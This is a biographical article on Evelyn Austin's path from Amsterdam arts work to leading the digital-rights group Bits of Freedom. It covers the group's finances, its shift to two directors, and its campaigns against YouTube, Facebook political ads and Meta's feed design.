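# Evelyn Austin: career in digital rights and leadership of Bits of Freedom

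## From art and media to Bits of Freedom, up to 2019

Evelyn Austin is the executive director (*algemeen directeur*) of Bits of Freedom, a non-profit organisation in Amsterdam that campaigns for privacy and freedom of communication online. These are digital rights, meaning fundamental rights as they apply to digital technology. Austin joined the staff in December 2014 and became director on 23 September 2019. Austin had worked in the Amsterdam art world as a curator, a head of communications and an editor of an art journal, whereas the two previous directors came from a law firm and from innovation work at Shell.

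### Bits of Freedom before 2014

Bits of Freedom gives 1999 as its founding year on its 25th-anniversary website; other accounts give 2000. It grew out of XS4ALL, a Dutch internet provider with an activist streak. In its early years, Bits of Freedom helped found European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital-rights organisations that now has members in more than 25 countries. The first employees of Bits of Freedom worked on encryption, freedom of expression and data retention (the storing of records about people's communications) using a land line and a plain-text newsletter, according to EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight* (2016), a profile that Bits of Freedom wrote about itself.

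Much of Bits of Freedom's early work resulted from the attacks of 11 September 2001. Dutch proposals of the time included compulsory identification from the age of 12, biometric chips in passports and wider police access to telecom data. Bits of Freedom gave the government both solicited and unsolicited advice on them. In 2002 it held the first Dutch Big Brother Awards, negative prizes for the year's worst violations of privacy.

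Money ran short in 2006, and Bits of Freedom suspended most of its activities for three years. Ot van Daalen relaunched it in 2009 with financial support from XS4ALL. He had previously worked at the law firm De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek, according to *O.L. van Daalen*, a staff page of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR). Under him, the organisation combined lobbying with public campaigns. In 2010 it fought a plan by the music copyright society Buma/Stemra to charge for videos embedded in blogs, and it began a "blackbook" of data breaches. In 2012 the Netherlands became the first country in Europe with a law protecting net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Bits of Freedom and its volunteers had taken part in the campaign that preceded the law.

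Hans de Zwart became director of Bits of Freedom on 1 October 2013. The organisation's *Hans de Zwart New Director, starting October 1st 2013* (2013) lists earlier work as a physical education teacher in Amsterdam, as owner of an open-source learning technology company, and then in innovation at Shell. De Zwart was already a guest speaker in the organisation's volunteer network. In De Zwart's first full year as director, Bits of Freedom began holding offline events. It ran Cryptoparties and Privacy Cafés, where people could learn to chat securely or browse anonymously. On 5 May 2014 it held the first Godwin Lecture, on privacy and freedom in a historical context, with the Resistance Museum and the news site De Correspondent. Austin's experience was much closer to organising evenings for the general public than to drafting advice on telecom law.

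### Mediamatic and Kunstlicht

Bits of Freedom's announcement of the appointment, *Evelyn Austin our new Director from 23 September 2019* (2019), gives the fullest account of Austin's earlier jobs. Austin was a curator and head of communications at Mediamatic before December 2014, according to the announcement, which gives no years for either position.

Mediamatic is an Amsterdam cultural institution that Willem Velthoven co-founded in 1983. It says it is interested in cultural developments that accompany new technologies and in technologies that set off cultural developments. Its programme ranged widely. An undated list of the people and organisations around it, apparently from about 2013, includes poets, a bamboo architect, a specialist in the design of fungal materials and two dairy cows from a project to make toasted sandwiches from scratch. Nothing ties Austin to any of these projects.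 The same list includes Bits of Freedom, with a short description of its work on privacy, so the two organisations had some contact around that time. Such contacts may have led Austin from Mediamatic to Bits of Freedom, but no source describes how the move came about.

Austin's work at *Kunstlicht*, an academic journal for art, visual culture and architecture, is better documented. According to the journal's *About* page, volunteers have run it since its founding in 1980, and its editorial board consists of students and alumni of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. This does not establish that Austin studied there, and Austin's published biographies list no degree or university.

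On 12 March 2012 Austin circulated *Artists and Writers* (2012), a call for papers from the journal *Kunstlicht*, on nettime-nl, a Dutch mailing list for criticism of the internet. According to the unsigned text, painters and poets worked together more closely in the twentieth-century avant-gardes than ever before, and the exchanges between Picasso and Guillaume Apollinaire hastened the development of Modernism. In the 1950s, American painters and poets collaborated constantly, while the critic Clement Greenberg wanted literary elements out of the visual arts. Yet scholars paid little attention to the resulting works because the works belonged fully to neither the study of art nor the study of literature. *Kunstlicht* invited authors to put these works at the centre and see what changed.

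The call appears to have led to the double issue *Ut pictura poesis*, which Austin introduced with Ragna Manz. The title is Horace's dictum that a poem is like a painting. In their *Editorial*, Austin and Manz ask whether it still holds after so much change in the arts, or whether the American poet John Ashbery was right in 1977 to begin a poem by declaring the phrase out of date. They find the relationship between the two arts "as opaque, if not more so, than ever before". They argue with some confidence that critics have at times ignored the other discipline, while artists and writers have always paid attention to each other, whether from admiration or rivalry.

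Several of the articles they introduce support this with examples. Marieke Winkler asks whether the supposedly natural differences between word and image came from critics' ideology. Jos ten Berge shows that the division between art history and literary history hid a parallel between the Situationists' visual work and the Beat poets' writing in 1959. Kent Minturn recovers the literary ancestry of art brut, which the same division had obscured. Austin's own article in the issue, like those by Maarten van Gageldonk and Harmony Wolfe, is about places where the border between the visual and the literary blurs or disappears.

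DBNL's *Evelyn Austin*, an author page in the digital library of Dutch literature, lists a 2014 article on the New York School of poets in a Dutch journal of periodical studies. Its author is very probably the director of Bits of Freedom. No biography connects the two, but Ashbery is central to the article, as he is to the opening of the *Kunstlicht* editorial. Critics had hesitated to treat the New York School as an organised group. Austin's *Locus Solus* (2014) draws on close reading and archival research to argue that the poets did want to appear as a joint force, and that they used the first three volumes of their magazine *Locus Solus* as a long manifesto, presenting their own poetics, claiming a lineage and putting forward younger successors.

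Also in 2014, Austin wrote the editorial for *Auga*, an issue of *Kunstlicht* about windows. (*Auga* is Old Norse for "eye", and "window" comes from the Old Norse for "wind-eye".) Kunstlicht's *Vol. 35, 2014, no. 1, Auga* (2017) lists contributions on the view through omnibus windows in a picture by Mary Cassatt, the glass pavilions of the artist Dan Graham, Paul Scheerbart's vision of a translucent architecture, post-war religious buildings in the United States and the shrines of Sufi saints in Istanbul. The artists' contributions include "Harmony by Restriction by Geometry" by Lilian Stolk, who is also on Mediamatic's list and who started an organisation with Austin in 2016.

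### The Hmm

Austin and Stolk founded The Hmm in Amsterdam in 2016, according to its entry in Monoskop, an online reference work on art and media. Austin had by then worked in advocacy at Bits of Freedom for more than a year, and combined that job with cultural work until 2019.

In its early form, The Hmm was an evening of very short talks. Mediamatic's *The Hmm with Ward Janssen* (2018) compares it to a live version of Tumblr, a blogging site where users scroll through images. Mediamatic, Austin's former employer, hosted the edition of 25 April 2018, which Ward Janssen co-curated. The artist Geoffrey Lillemon presented ten internet absurdities. Iris de Graaf of the public broadcaster NOS spoke about Russian Instagram, Manique Hendricks about virtual supermodels, and Karin van Es about "liveness" in an age of surveillance media, a subject that would also have suited a Bits of Freedom event.

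Mediamatic billed the 2018 evening as lectures on contemporary visual culture, and Bits of Freedom used almost the same phrase for the platform a year later. The Hmm has since broadened its remit and now calls itself a platform for internet cultures. Its activities include online editorials, expert advice and educational programmes, and its subjects include how large technology companies work and affect society, according to *The Hmm*, a page on the website of the Amsterdam art space Framer Framed. More than 250 makers and thinkers have appeared on its stage, a total that includes the years after Austin's involvement.

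Austin led the business side and shared the creative lead. In September 2019, Bits of Freedom wrote that Austin had held that role "until now", which suggests that Austin gave it up on becoming director. Stolk stayed on, and PublicSpaces' *Lilian Stolk*, a conference biography, gives Stolk's title as general director. The later programme was therefore the work of Stolk and the team there. It included an evening in April 2022, advertised in Het Nieuwe Instituut's *The Hmm @ 4 locations* (2022), when eight speakers appeared at four venues in four provinces at once to test whether an audience needs to be in one place to feel together.

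In 2019 Austin sat on the advisory board for the Grant Programme for Digital Culture of the Stimuleringsfonds Creatieve Industrie, the Dutch state's culture fund for architecture, design and digital culture. According to the fund's official grant rules, *Deelregeling Digitale Cultuur* (2017), it supports unusual and innovative projects by designers, makers and cultural institutions. There is no record of when Austin joined the board or which applications Austin advised on.

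### The first day

Austin started at Bits of Freedom on 16 December 2014. Ten years later, in an article for Bits of Freedom about a change in its leadership, Austin recalled that the organisation had hosted Edward Snowden live that same day at the Big Brother Awards, in Amsterdam's city theatre. Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US intelligence agency NSA, was living in Russia and spoke by video link. According to Computable (2014), a Dutch IT trade publication, Bits of Freedom said it was the first time Snowden had spoken directly to a Dutch audience. Visitors could ask questions only by emailing them beforehand.

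Edward Snowden received the Winston Award, a positive prize named after the main character of George Orwell's *1984*, at the tenth Dutch Big Brother Awards. Van der Kroft (2014), in *Edward Snowden honoured during Dutch Big Brother Awards ceremony*, reports that a jury of experts gave a negative prize to Dutch schools for giving educational publishers access to pupils' personal data. The public voted to give the other to Ivo Opstelten, the minister of security and justice, partly over plans to keep data retention, according to the same report. Van der Kroft, who worked at Bits of Freedom, counts this as Opstelten's third award, while NL Times' *Edward Snowden lashes out at Netherlands on privacy* (2014) counts it as his fourth.

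Snowden used the occasion to criticise Dutch policy. The government wanted to let its two intelligence services, the AIVD and the MIVD, intercept cable traffic in bulk, although the law then allowed only targeted taps. Snowden said the Netherlands had failed to learn from the disclosures and was making its laws worse. He also objected to a proposed power to make suspects hand over their encryption passwords, which he described as forcing people to testify against themselves. The bulk interception plan became the subject of Bits of Freedom's largest campaign of the next few years.

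Austin's reasons for moving into advocacy are less clear. Austin's recollection of the first day includes no reason for taking the job, only the remark that after ten years Austin still could not imagine a better place to work. Austin's biographies do not present the move as a break. CPDP's *Evelyn Austin*, written for a conference on privacy and data protection, says that Austin has worked "at the intersection of technology and society" for over 15 years. That period must have begun by 2011, well before the job at Bits of Freedom, so it includes some of the years in the arts. This description places Mediamatic and Bits of Freedom in the same field, which is plausible given what Mediamatic did, but it was written in hindsight.

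### Movement builder

Austin's staff title was "movement builder", and the role included building up the organisation's volunteer base. A May 2015 photograph of the small team, in the EDRi profile, shows eight people, including Austin. The profile, from January 2016, lists Austin as the contact for anyone who wanted to help with the Privacy Cafés or the Internet Freedom Toolbox, a guide to privacy-friendly tools that Bits of Freedom had launched in 2013. Readers could also write to Austin to exchange ideas on teaching digital self-defence to people without technical knowledge.

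The main source for what Austin did between then and 2019 is again the Bits of Freedom announcement of its new director. Bits of Freedom had good reason to describe its choice generously, and other evidence supports some of the announcement's claims better than others.

Austin was responsible for the last three editions of the Big Brother Awards before September 2019. The event was already theatrical. In 2014 musicians composed privacy protest songs for it, and the designer Aral Balkan gave a keynote on the business models behind surveillance. Bits of Freedom's *Big Brother Awards 2015 Wednesday 28 October in Amsterdam* (2015) lists a performance called Little Sister, in which visitors did the surveilling themselves, a "Consulate of Google" that issued Google passports, and a conversation with the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The nominees that year included the head of the national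 police, for the use of "predictive policing". There is no evidence that Austin ran the 2015 edition, and if the awards stayed annual, Austin's three came later. The 2015 programme still gives an idea of the kind of production Austin took on, for which a curator's experience was plainly useful.

Austin also produced and hosted a podcast, *Insert User*. Bits of Freedom's anniversary website dates the launch of its Dutch podcast to 2020, after Austin became director, so that entry must refer to a different series or overlook the earlier one.

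In 2018 Austin secured a place for Bits of Freedom at all fourteen Liberation Day festivals, which are free and take place across the Netherlands every 5 May, the anniversary of the end of the German occupation. Bits of Freedom had held the Godwin Lecture in Amsterdam on the same date in 2014, but a lecture like that reaches people who already care about the subject, while festival crowds mostly come for the music. Bits of Freedom did not report how many people it spoke to or recruited at the festivals.

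Bits of Freedom wrote in 2019 that, on Austin's initiative, its group of regular volunteers had "skyrocketed" to 750 and its first local chapters had started. It gave no earlier figure and did not define a regular volunteer, so the rate of growth is unknown, as are the number of chapters and their locations. In 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation came into full effect, and Bits of Freedom released My Data Done Right, a tool for requesting one's personal data from companies. That year it also campaigned for months against the *sleepwet*, or "dragnet law", which gave the intelligence services the bulk powers that Snowden had attacked in 2014. Voters rejected the law in a referendum. A campaign on that scale would have attracted volunteers to almost any organisation, but Austin's job was to keep them after the vote.

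By 2019 Austin's work had also expanded beyond her job title. She raised the money for several of these projects and appeared in the news on freedom of communication, criticising YouTube for blocking the women's rights organisation Women on Waves and Facebook for what it had told the Dutch parliament about election manipulation.

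## Directing Bits of Freedom since 2019

### The handover

Hans de Zwart thought that no one should lead Bits of Freedom for too long, and he announced his departure while the organisation was doing well. This gave the board time to set up an application procedure in consultation with staff. Open recruitment began early in 2019. On 19 June Bits of Freedom announced Austin as its next director, and she started on 23 September. De Zwart stayed until 1 January 2020 to hand over the work.

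According to Bits of Freedom, the board chose Austin from several very strong candidates for her "strong vision, financial insight, and her heart for personnel issues". In its 2019 annual report, Bits of Freedom (2020) added that she had a clear view of how social trends were changing the concept of privacy and how the organisation could respond. Bits of Freedom has since changed most in two of these areas, its finances and its staff.

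Austin has come closest to explaining her 2014 move in a short statement for the same report. She wrote that she had always been interested in technology because "the tools we have determine what we do", and that she had come to Bits of Freedom "through the arts", as an organiser, editor and researcher.

### The first full year

Austin took over an organisation with an income of €653,657 and 3,122 regular donors. For 2020, Bits of Freedom budgeted for 8.5 full-time posts, filled by eight people working at least four days a week and three part-timers. In March 2020, after the pandemic began, it worked out several financial scenarios and postponed some of its hiring, since staff costs were the only large item it could cut. It spent €431,000 on staff that year instead of the planned €618,000.

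Bits of Freedom avoided the expected shortfall. Its *Annual Report 2020* (2021) put income at €862,246, more than €100,000 above budget. The organisation lost 454 regular donors and gained 598, while foundations gave far more than it had expected. Its continuity reserve, kept for emergencies, grew from €341,427 to €605,185. Volunteers were less active, which Bits of Freedom attributed to the pandemic and the lack of a movement builder. A colleague took over that post, which Austin had previously held, from 2021.

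Also in 2020, Bits of Freedom set out five principles for its role as an employer: a secure livelihood, equal opportunities, control over one's work, a healthy work-life balance, and professional development. It wrote that burnout was "all too common in our field". By the end of 2024 it had introduced a sabbatical policy, a confidential adviser and a complaints procedure, and had raised the training budget. On 1 January 2025 it cut the working week from 40 hours to 36. It still has no pension scheme. Employees receive an extra 10 percent of their gross salary and have to arrange their own pension.

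### More staff, and more foundation money

Bits of Freedom hired its fifteenth employee in December 2024 and had a sixteenth by February 2025. In October 2026 it described itself as a team of about 19. Under its current strategy, which staff developed under Austin's leadership in 2024 and which runs until 2027, it expects to have about 23 employees and two permanent internships. To reach that size before the strategy ends, it would have to add about four people in at most 14 months, after growing by about four in the previous 22.

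Bits of Freedom has fallen behind its hiring plans before. It budgeted for 16 full-time posts in 2025 but filled an average of 12.4, up from 10.3 in 2024, according to its audited accounts, *Jaarrekening 2025* (2026). Late hiring explains much of why its deficit that year was €79,000 rather than the budgeted €568,000.

The table gives income in thousands of euros, without interest. The figures for 2023 come from Bits of Freedom's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

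| Year | Individual donors | Foundations | Companies | Projects | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 297 | 208 | 80 | 66 | 3 | 654 |
| 2020 | 315 | 372 | 98 | 71 | 6 | 862 |
| 2023 | 381 | 684 | 112 | 315 | 7 | 1,499 |
| 2024 | 465 | 869 | 111 | 317 | 7 | 1,769 |
| 2025 | 466 | 1,081 | 57 | 150 | 65 | 1,819 |

Bits of Freedom's income almost tripled between 2019 and 2025, and foundations supplied three quarters of the increase. Individuals gave over 50 percent more, but their share of the total fell from 46 percent to about 26 percent. In June 2020, near the start of Austin's directorship, the organisation expected individual donors to provide 61 percent of its income by 2024. In its 2025 accounts, it still states a target of at least a third from individuals, but forecasts a share of about 18 percent in five years' time.

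Corporate support fell in 2025. Bits of Freedom's *Supporters & finances* (2026) attributes this to the loss of one major corporate donor and the absence of one-off gifts. But the number of regular donors rose to 3,591, which Bits of Freedom credits partly to its lawsuit against Meta and a campaign to help people leave Big Tech.

Bits of Freedom takes no money from governments or Big Tech, to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. It also limits what companies may give. Its funding page gives the maximum as 2.5 percent of its annual budget per company, while its accounts give it as 10 percent of the continuity reserve. The organization prefers many small corporate supporters to a few large ones, so that either side can end the relationship without damaging the work.

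Bits of Freedom publishes no such ceiling for foundations. Nine non-profit funders each give it between €30,000 and €400,000 a year under multi-year agreements. A funder at the top of that range would provide more than a fifth of its 2025 income, and losing it would hurt far more than losing any company's support. The Ford Foundation gave $50,000 in general support for the year from May 2019, and Bits of Freedom listed it as a core funder in 2019 and 2020 but no longer in 2024. The core funders in 2024 included the Adessium Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, the Limelight Foundation and SIDN, the registry for Dutch internet addresses. Bits of Freedom now wants to raise its reserve from 25 to at least 40 percent of annual costs, because political uncertainty around the world also affects its funders.

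In both 2024 and 2025, Bits of Freedom received funding from the Creative Industries Fund NL (Stimuleringsfonds Creatieve Industrie), one of the Dutch state's culture funds. This appears to conflict with the ban on government funding. Bits of Freedom may not consider the fund part of the government because it awards grants independently of ministers, but it has not explained this distinction in its annual reports.

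### The case for two directors

In December 2024 Austin announced that two directors would run Bits of Freedom from 2025. The executive director would be responsible for external strategy and a new managing director for internal strategy. Austin wrote that she had known from the start, in 2019, that the director's role would eventually have to change, because the organisation was growing and ideas about what makes a good leader were changing. Staff and board discussed the plan with her, and external advisers helped design the new structure.

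Austin first argues that an organisation is more resilient to sudden events and planned departures when it depends less on one person. De Zwart had made a similar point when he left, and the 2019 handover illustrates it, since he had to stay on for three months to make it go smoothly. With two directors, one can provide continuity while the other leaves. This protection is only partial, however, when the two do different work. A managing director who runs finance and personnel cannot simply step in for a colleague who knows the ministries and the press, unless the two deliberately keep each other informed.

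Austin also expects a second director to improve decisions. A sole director can consult the board, but it meets only a few times a year (at least four, under the organisation's rules), whereas a fellow director is at work every day. Austin believes that the best ideas come from collaboration, and that a critical partnership at the top sets an example for everyone else. The benefit is plausible for large strategic choices, but consulting a second person on small ones may just take time.

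Bits of Freedom says the same partnership should reduce blind spots and make it easier to "question, scrutinize and hold management accountable". This argument is weaker, because although two directors can correct each other, employees who disagree with both of them face a more united management than before. Outside scrutiny still has to come from the board, which acts as employer and oversees financial policy. Its five members in 2025 were Sophie Logothetis, the chair since 2020, Zusanna Leutscher-Kok, Peter Rampertaap, Marjolein Lanzing and Rosien van Toor. Van Toor coaches organisations in self-management, which is useful experience for a board supervising a new leadership model. Each member receives €500 a year.

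Finally, Austin argues that two 36-hour posts will, "in theory and in practice", be attractive and accessible to a greater diversity of people than one post that takes over its holder's life. She says the directors will have time for commitments outside work and can share successes and burdens. The first appointment could not test this, because Bits of Freedom looked for internal candidates and would have advertised elsewhere only if it had found none.

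Austin's article discusses benefits but not costs. The most obvious cost is the second director's pay, which came to €54,173 for the part of 2025 that the accounts cover. Spending on management and administration also rose, from 2.9 percent of all expenditure in 2024 to 8.2 percent in 2025, but Bits of Freedom changed how it allocates costs between those years, so having two directors may explain little of the rise.

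Uncertainty about who has the last word could be a bigger problem. Bits of Freedom's articles of association, last amended in July 2020, define a single *Directeur* (Bits of Freedom, 2020). According to its funding page, the executive director handles day-to-day and strategic management, and the board appoints and can dismiss the executive director. On paper, then, Austin has final responsibility below the board. That would settle most disputes, but it also makes the leadership less equal than the word "shared" suggests. Bits of Freedom has not published a rule for what happens when its directors disagree, and many decisions are both internal and external. Hiring another lobbyist, for example, involves strategy, budget and personnel.

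Like Bits of Freedom, the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports lawsuits over human rights in the digital sphere, has co-directors. It permanently adopted what it calls a distributed leadership model in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The word "permanently" suggests that it was satisfied with a trial. Neither organisation has published an evaluation showing whether decisions improved.

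### Nico Voskamp and the division of tasks

Nico Voskamp became the first managing director on 1 February 2025. He had joined Bits of Freedom in 2021 to work on partnerships and development. In that job he improved the donor software, revived the webshop and added a tip button to the website for one-off gifts. Before that he had advised artists and cultural institutions on funding at the crowdfunding platform Voordekunst and held commercial roles at several companies. In 2023 he completed a master's degree in business process management and IT with a thesis on algorithmic decision-making.

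Bits of Freedom wrote that Voskamp had convinced it with his ideas on financial strategy and growth, and with "his heart for personnel". When the board chose Austin in 2019, it praised her for three strengths. It listed vision first, and the other two were much the same as Voskamp's. The split gave him responsibility for those two areas and left her with vision.

The accounts list Voskamp as a member of the directorate only from 4 June 2025, four months after he started, without explaining the gap. Both directors signed those accounts in June 2026 and have full-time contracts of 36 hours. Policy staff answer to Austin. Bits of Freedom's *Vacature* (2026), a job advertisement for an adviser on privacy and AI, places the post directly under the executive director, although both directors' names appear at the top.

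The accounts list two outside positions for Austin, one in a group that gives SIDN feedback on its strategy and one on the advisory board of Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online abuse. Disclosing the SIDN position matters because SIDN is also one of Bits of Freedom's funders.

### Partners in 2025

In its plans for 2025, Bits of Freedom wrote that it expected, for the first time, to have to work hard to protect the legal framework in which it operates. It feared that the government would restrict laws on class actions and open government, which citizens and organisations use to hold the state to account. It also objected to a bill on the transparency of civil society organisations, which it said would let the government obstruct foundations and associations without going to court. It proposed to work with about fifty organisations, activists and individuals, including people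 from the judiciary and journalism.

Bits of Freedom and the Democracy and Media Foundation, one of its regular funders, brought together more than fifty people and organisations from different parts of civil society to strengthen what Bits of Freedom calls countervailing power. Bits of Freedom's *Annual report 2025* (2026) describes this as an initial meeting and mentions no resulting agreement or joint programme.

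Before that year's elections, Bits of Freedom compiled a "social security agenda" with a smaller coalition of Amnesty International Netherlands, SPEAK, Free Press Unlimited, the women's rights foundation Bureau Clara Wichmann, the policing reform group Controle Alt Delete, Transgender Network and the peace organisation PAX. Most of these groups do not specialise in technology. Their involvement fits the new strategy, in which digital rights are a means of protecting democracy and the rule of law.

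For its lobbying in The Hague, Bits of Freedom continued to work with Amnesty and four organisations closer to its own field: Open State Foundation, PublicSpaces, SETUP and Waag. The Gieskes-Strijbis Fund paid for part of this collaboration. In Brussels, Bits of Freedom worked through EDRi, as it had since long before Austin became director.

### Still in post in late 2026

Austin has led Bits of Freedom for more than seven years, longer than De Zwart did. The job advertisement of 9 October 2026, which was open for applications until 22 November, names her as *algemeen directeur*. On 3 December 2026, the organisation's home page still listed Austin and Voskamp among its 16 team members.

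## Austin's public positions and the objections to them

Austin has written and spoken publicly mainly about the power of a few large technology companies over what people can say and see online. In 2018 and 2019, as a member of staff, she wrote about YouTube's removal of abortion information and about political advertising on Facebook. As executive director, she has spoken mostly about a lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. She first asked platforms to explain their decisions, and later turned to European law to change how they work.

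### YouTube and Women on Waves

Women on Waves is a Dutch organisation that campaigns for access to safe abortion. Its YouTube videos gave medical information in a dozen languages. In January 2018 YouTube took down the accounts of Women on Waves and its sister organisation, Women on Web, for violating the "community guidelines", without giving specifics. An appeal through YouTube's procedure had no effect. YouTube restored both accounts after the organisations issued a press release.

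In April, thirty days before Ireland's abortion referendum, YouTube suspended Women on Waves again for the same reason, although the organisation had uploaded nothing since January. This time tweets to YouTube and its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, seem to have prompted a review, which found no violation. On 15 June YouTube removed one of Women on Web's videos and soon afterwards the whole account. It rejected an appeal on 18 June but reversed its decision two days later, after Bits of Freedom contacted its Dutch office.

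This chronology comes from Bits of Freedom's *Women on Waves' three YouTube suspensions this year* (2018). EDRi published a version under Austin's name. The title refers to three suspensions of Women on Waves, but Austin describes the account that YouTube took down in June as belonging to Women on Web.

In May, Bits of Freedom and the two organisations had asked YouTube Netherlands why and how the accounts had been flagged, and how YouTube had decided to restore them. YouTube replied that this was internal information. When they pressed, it said it took down so much content each day that mistakes were bound to happen.

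Austin concluded that users could not rely on YouTube's complaints procedure. Women on Waves got its account back because it knew journalists and had prominent followers, advantages that most people whose videos disappear don't have. She also thought YouTube's size made its mistakes more serious. People go there first to look for video, telecom providers in many countries let customers watch it without using up their data, and in many countries it is much safer to visit youtube.com than womenonwaves.org.

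Austin asked for "more meaningful insight" into content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions to remove, restrict or allow what users post. This was a fairly modest request under a headline against letting internet companies "police our speech". She did not say who should moderate content instead.

YouTube's answer about volume is partly convincing, because even a low error rate produces many wrongful removals when a company makes a very large number of decisions. Platforms are also under pressure to remove more. Keller and Leerssen's *Facts and Where to Find Them* describes calls by policymakers around the world for laws that would make platforms do more against illegal and even merely "harmful" content. But volume is a weaker explanation for YouTube's second mistake with the Women on Waves account, because YouTube had already reviewed and restored the account and there was nothing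 new on it to review.

YouTube took down Women on Waves' account a fourth time while *Nieuwsuur*, a Dutch television current affairs programme, was interviewing the organisation about the earlier suspensions. In response, Bits of Freedom's *YouTube puts uploaders, viewers and itself in a tough position* (2018) suggested that moderators should see a warning if YouTube had wrongly blocked an account before, and that another person should then check the decision. It conceded that this would prevent only the most obvious errors, because someone will always object to videos about subjects such as sexual freedom or cannabis. It proposed having several platforms, each with its own audience and standards, so that people could leave one that handled complaints badly.

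EDRi's *ENDitorial* (2018) credits this second article to Bits of Freedom as an organisation, so the proposal may not be Austin's. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with her June article. Women on Waves needed YouTube because it had reach and people could visit it safely, and a smaller platform with a more tolerant policy might offer neither advantage.

### Facebook's promise to parliament

On 15 May 2019, shortly before the European Parliament elections, the Dutch House of Representatives held a round table on data and democracy. Facebook's head of Dutch public policy told MPs that people could now place political advertisements only in the country where they lived. Facebook had announced this rule at the end of March for the European elections. It had also promised to check the identity of political advertisers and show who had paid for each advertisement.

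Bits of Freedom tried to break the rule in both directions. From Germany, it used a German account to set up a page and post a political meme familiar in the Netherlands, then paid from a German bank account to show the meme to Dutch voters. From the Netherlands, it used a Dutch account and bank account to aim a meme about two German parties, the centre-right CDU and the far-right AfD, at Germans interested in those parties. Facebook did not stop either advertisement. Its system suggested adding people interested in "Nationalism" and "Military" to the German audience.

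Bloomberg's *Facebook Didn't Uphold Political Ads Policy, Rights Group Says* adds that the second advertisement targeted adults in Bielefeld. Within days it had 62 reactions and 16 comments, and more than 2,000 people had engaged with it. Bloomberg dates the upload to about two weeks before the elections, so this part of the test may have started before the round table.

In *Facebook lies to Dutch Parliament about election manipulation*, Austin (2019) presented the results as part of a pattern, arguing that Facebook had repeatedly shown "a complete disregard for our democracy, freedom of expression and privacy" rather than just making occasional mistakes. Bits of Freedom called on the House to act.

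Facebook told Bloomberg that "deciding whether an ad is political isn't always straightforward" and that its systems would work better if regulation set common standards for verifying political actors. This reasonably explains how a meme might get past a filter, but it does not make the statement to parliament true. The test showed that MPs had received false reassurance, but the word "lies" also implies that the Facebook employee knew it was false, which the test could not show.

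The test quickly had political effects. Bits of Freedom's *Facebook lies to Dutch Parliament about election manipulation* (2019) reports that on *Nieuwsuur* on 20 May, the Labour leader Lodewijk Asscher called Facebook a threat to democracy, and Kees Verhoeven of the liberal party D66 said it was time to stop trusting companies' promises and start regulating. On 5 June, a group of European politicians and activists, including the former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen, called for a Europe-wide inquiry into technology platforms and elections. Bloomberg reported that the Dutch findings had partly prompted the call.

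Asscher and his colleague Kuiken also put written questions to the interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren. Her reply is in Kuiken, Asscher and Ollongren's *Vragen van de leden Kuiken en Asscher* (2019), dated 19 June. Ollongren was disappointed that people could apparently get around Facebook's promises fairly easily, and she welcomed tests by organisations such as Bits of Freedom. When the MPs asked whether she agreed with a Bits of Freedom spokesperson that Facebook had lied to parliament, she avoided the question, replying that Facebook had introduced its transparency measures as promised but had carried them out imperfectly.

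Ollongren also defended self-regulation for the time being. She wrote that it placed responsibility on the companies and had produced more transparency at short notice. Neither the Dutch government nor the European Commission, she wrote, had the power to enforce full transparency of political advertising on Facebook. She added that any new law would have to cover other technology companies too, without making it hard for newcomers to compete. By then, Facebook was telling Bloomberg that self-regulation was not enough and that there was "an urgent need" to update legislation.

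Parliament still had difficulty questioning the companies six years later. In October 2025, two weeks before a national election, Facebook, TikTok, X and Google refused to send representatives to the lower house, according to NL Times' *Big tech refuses to speak to Dutch parliament about election influencing* (2025). By then, Bits of Freedom had sued Facebook's parent company.

### The case against Meta

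The lawsuit relied on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for online platforms. Facebook and Instagram use recommender systems, software that selects and orders the posts in a user's feed. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option without profiling for each of these systems. Profiling here means using personal data to predict what will hold someone's attention. Article 27 requires any function for choosing between options to be directly and easily accessible. Article 25 prohibits manipulative design, often called "dark patterns".

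Meta offered a chronological feed, but users had trouble finding it, and the apps went back to the profiled feed when users reopened them or moved to another section. Users who chose the chronological feed also lost direct access to features such as private messages. In its summons, Bits of Freedom added that the workings of Meta's profiling systems were largely secret and that users could not understand them.

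Austin has described the reasoning behind the case in Civitates' *Bits of Freedom*, a spring 2026 article that consists largely of her own account. The organisation had learned from its experience with European privacy law that large companies would probably not interpret the DSA the way it did, so it began to study the design of their platforms. This became more urgent when the United States changed its position towards Europe in early 2025.

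In April 2025 Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that supervises Meta under the DSA. Golunova (2025) reports in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* that talks with Meta failed. The Dutch government fell in June, and elections were due on 29 October. Austin says this was why Bits of Freedom decided to go to court. In September it started summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases that leads to a provisional ruling.

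Meta argued that the matter was for the European Commission and European regulators, not national courts. It also said that any measures should end with the elections, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. In *Ineffective by design*, Fabbri (2026) considers these last two arguments inconsistent and takes them as a sign that Meta did not intend to comply at all. That may be too harsh, since defendants often make alternative arguments. But Meta made most of the changes within about three months, half its minimum estimate.

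The Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom on 2 October 2025. It found that making users choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy. The court gave Meta two weeks to make Dutch users' choice of feed permanent and to make the option easy to find on the Facebook home page, in the Reels video sections of both platforms and on Instagram's Android home page. The penalty was €100,000 for each day Meta did not fully comply, up to €5 million.

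The ruling came too late for the elections. Meta asked for a postponement until 31 January 2026, and on 28 October, the day before the vote, the appeal court gave it until 31 December, as Bits of Freedom (2025) reported. Meta says it introduced the changes on 6 January for all but about 4 percent of users, who had to wait until mid-March because of technical problems. The delay could have cost Meta money under the order, but neither the later appeal judgment nor Bits of Freedom's announcements mention a payment.

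Meta also appealed against the ruling itself, but withdrew its substantive objections one working day before the hearing on 26 January 2026. The remaining dispute was mainly about urgency and penalties. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment of the multi-member civil chamber of 10 March 2026* (2026) held that the case was still urgent after the elections because it concerned continuing unlawful conduct and people's freedom to gather information. It raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days instead of 50.

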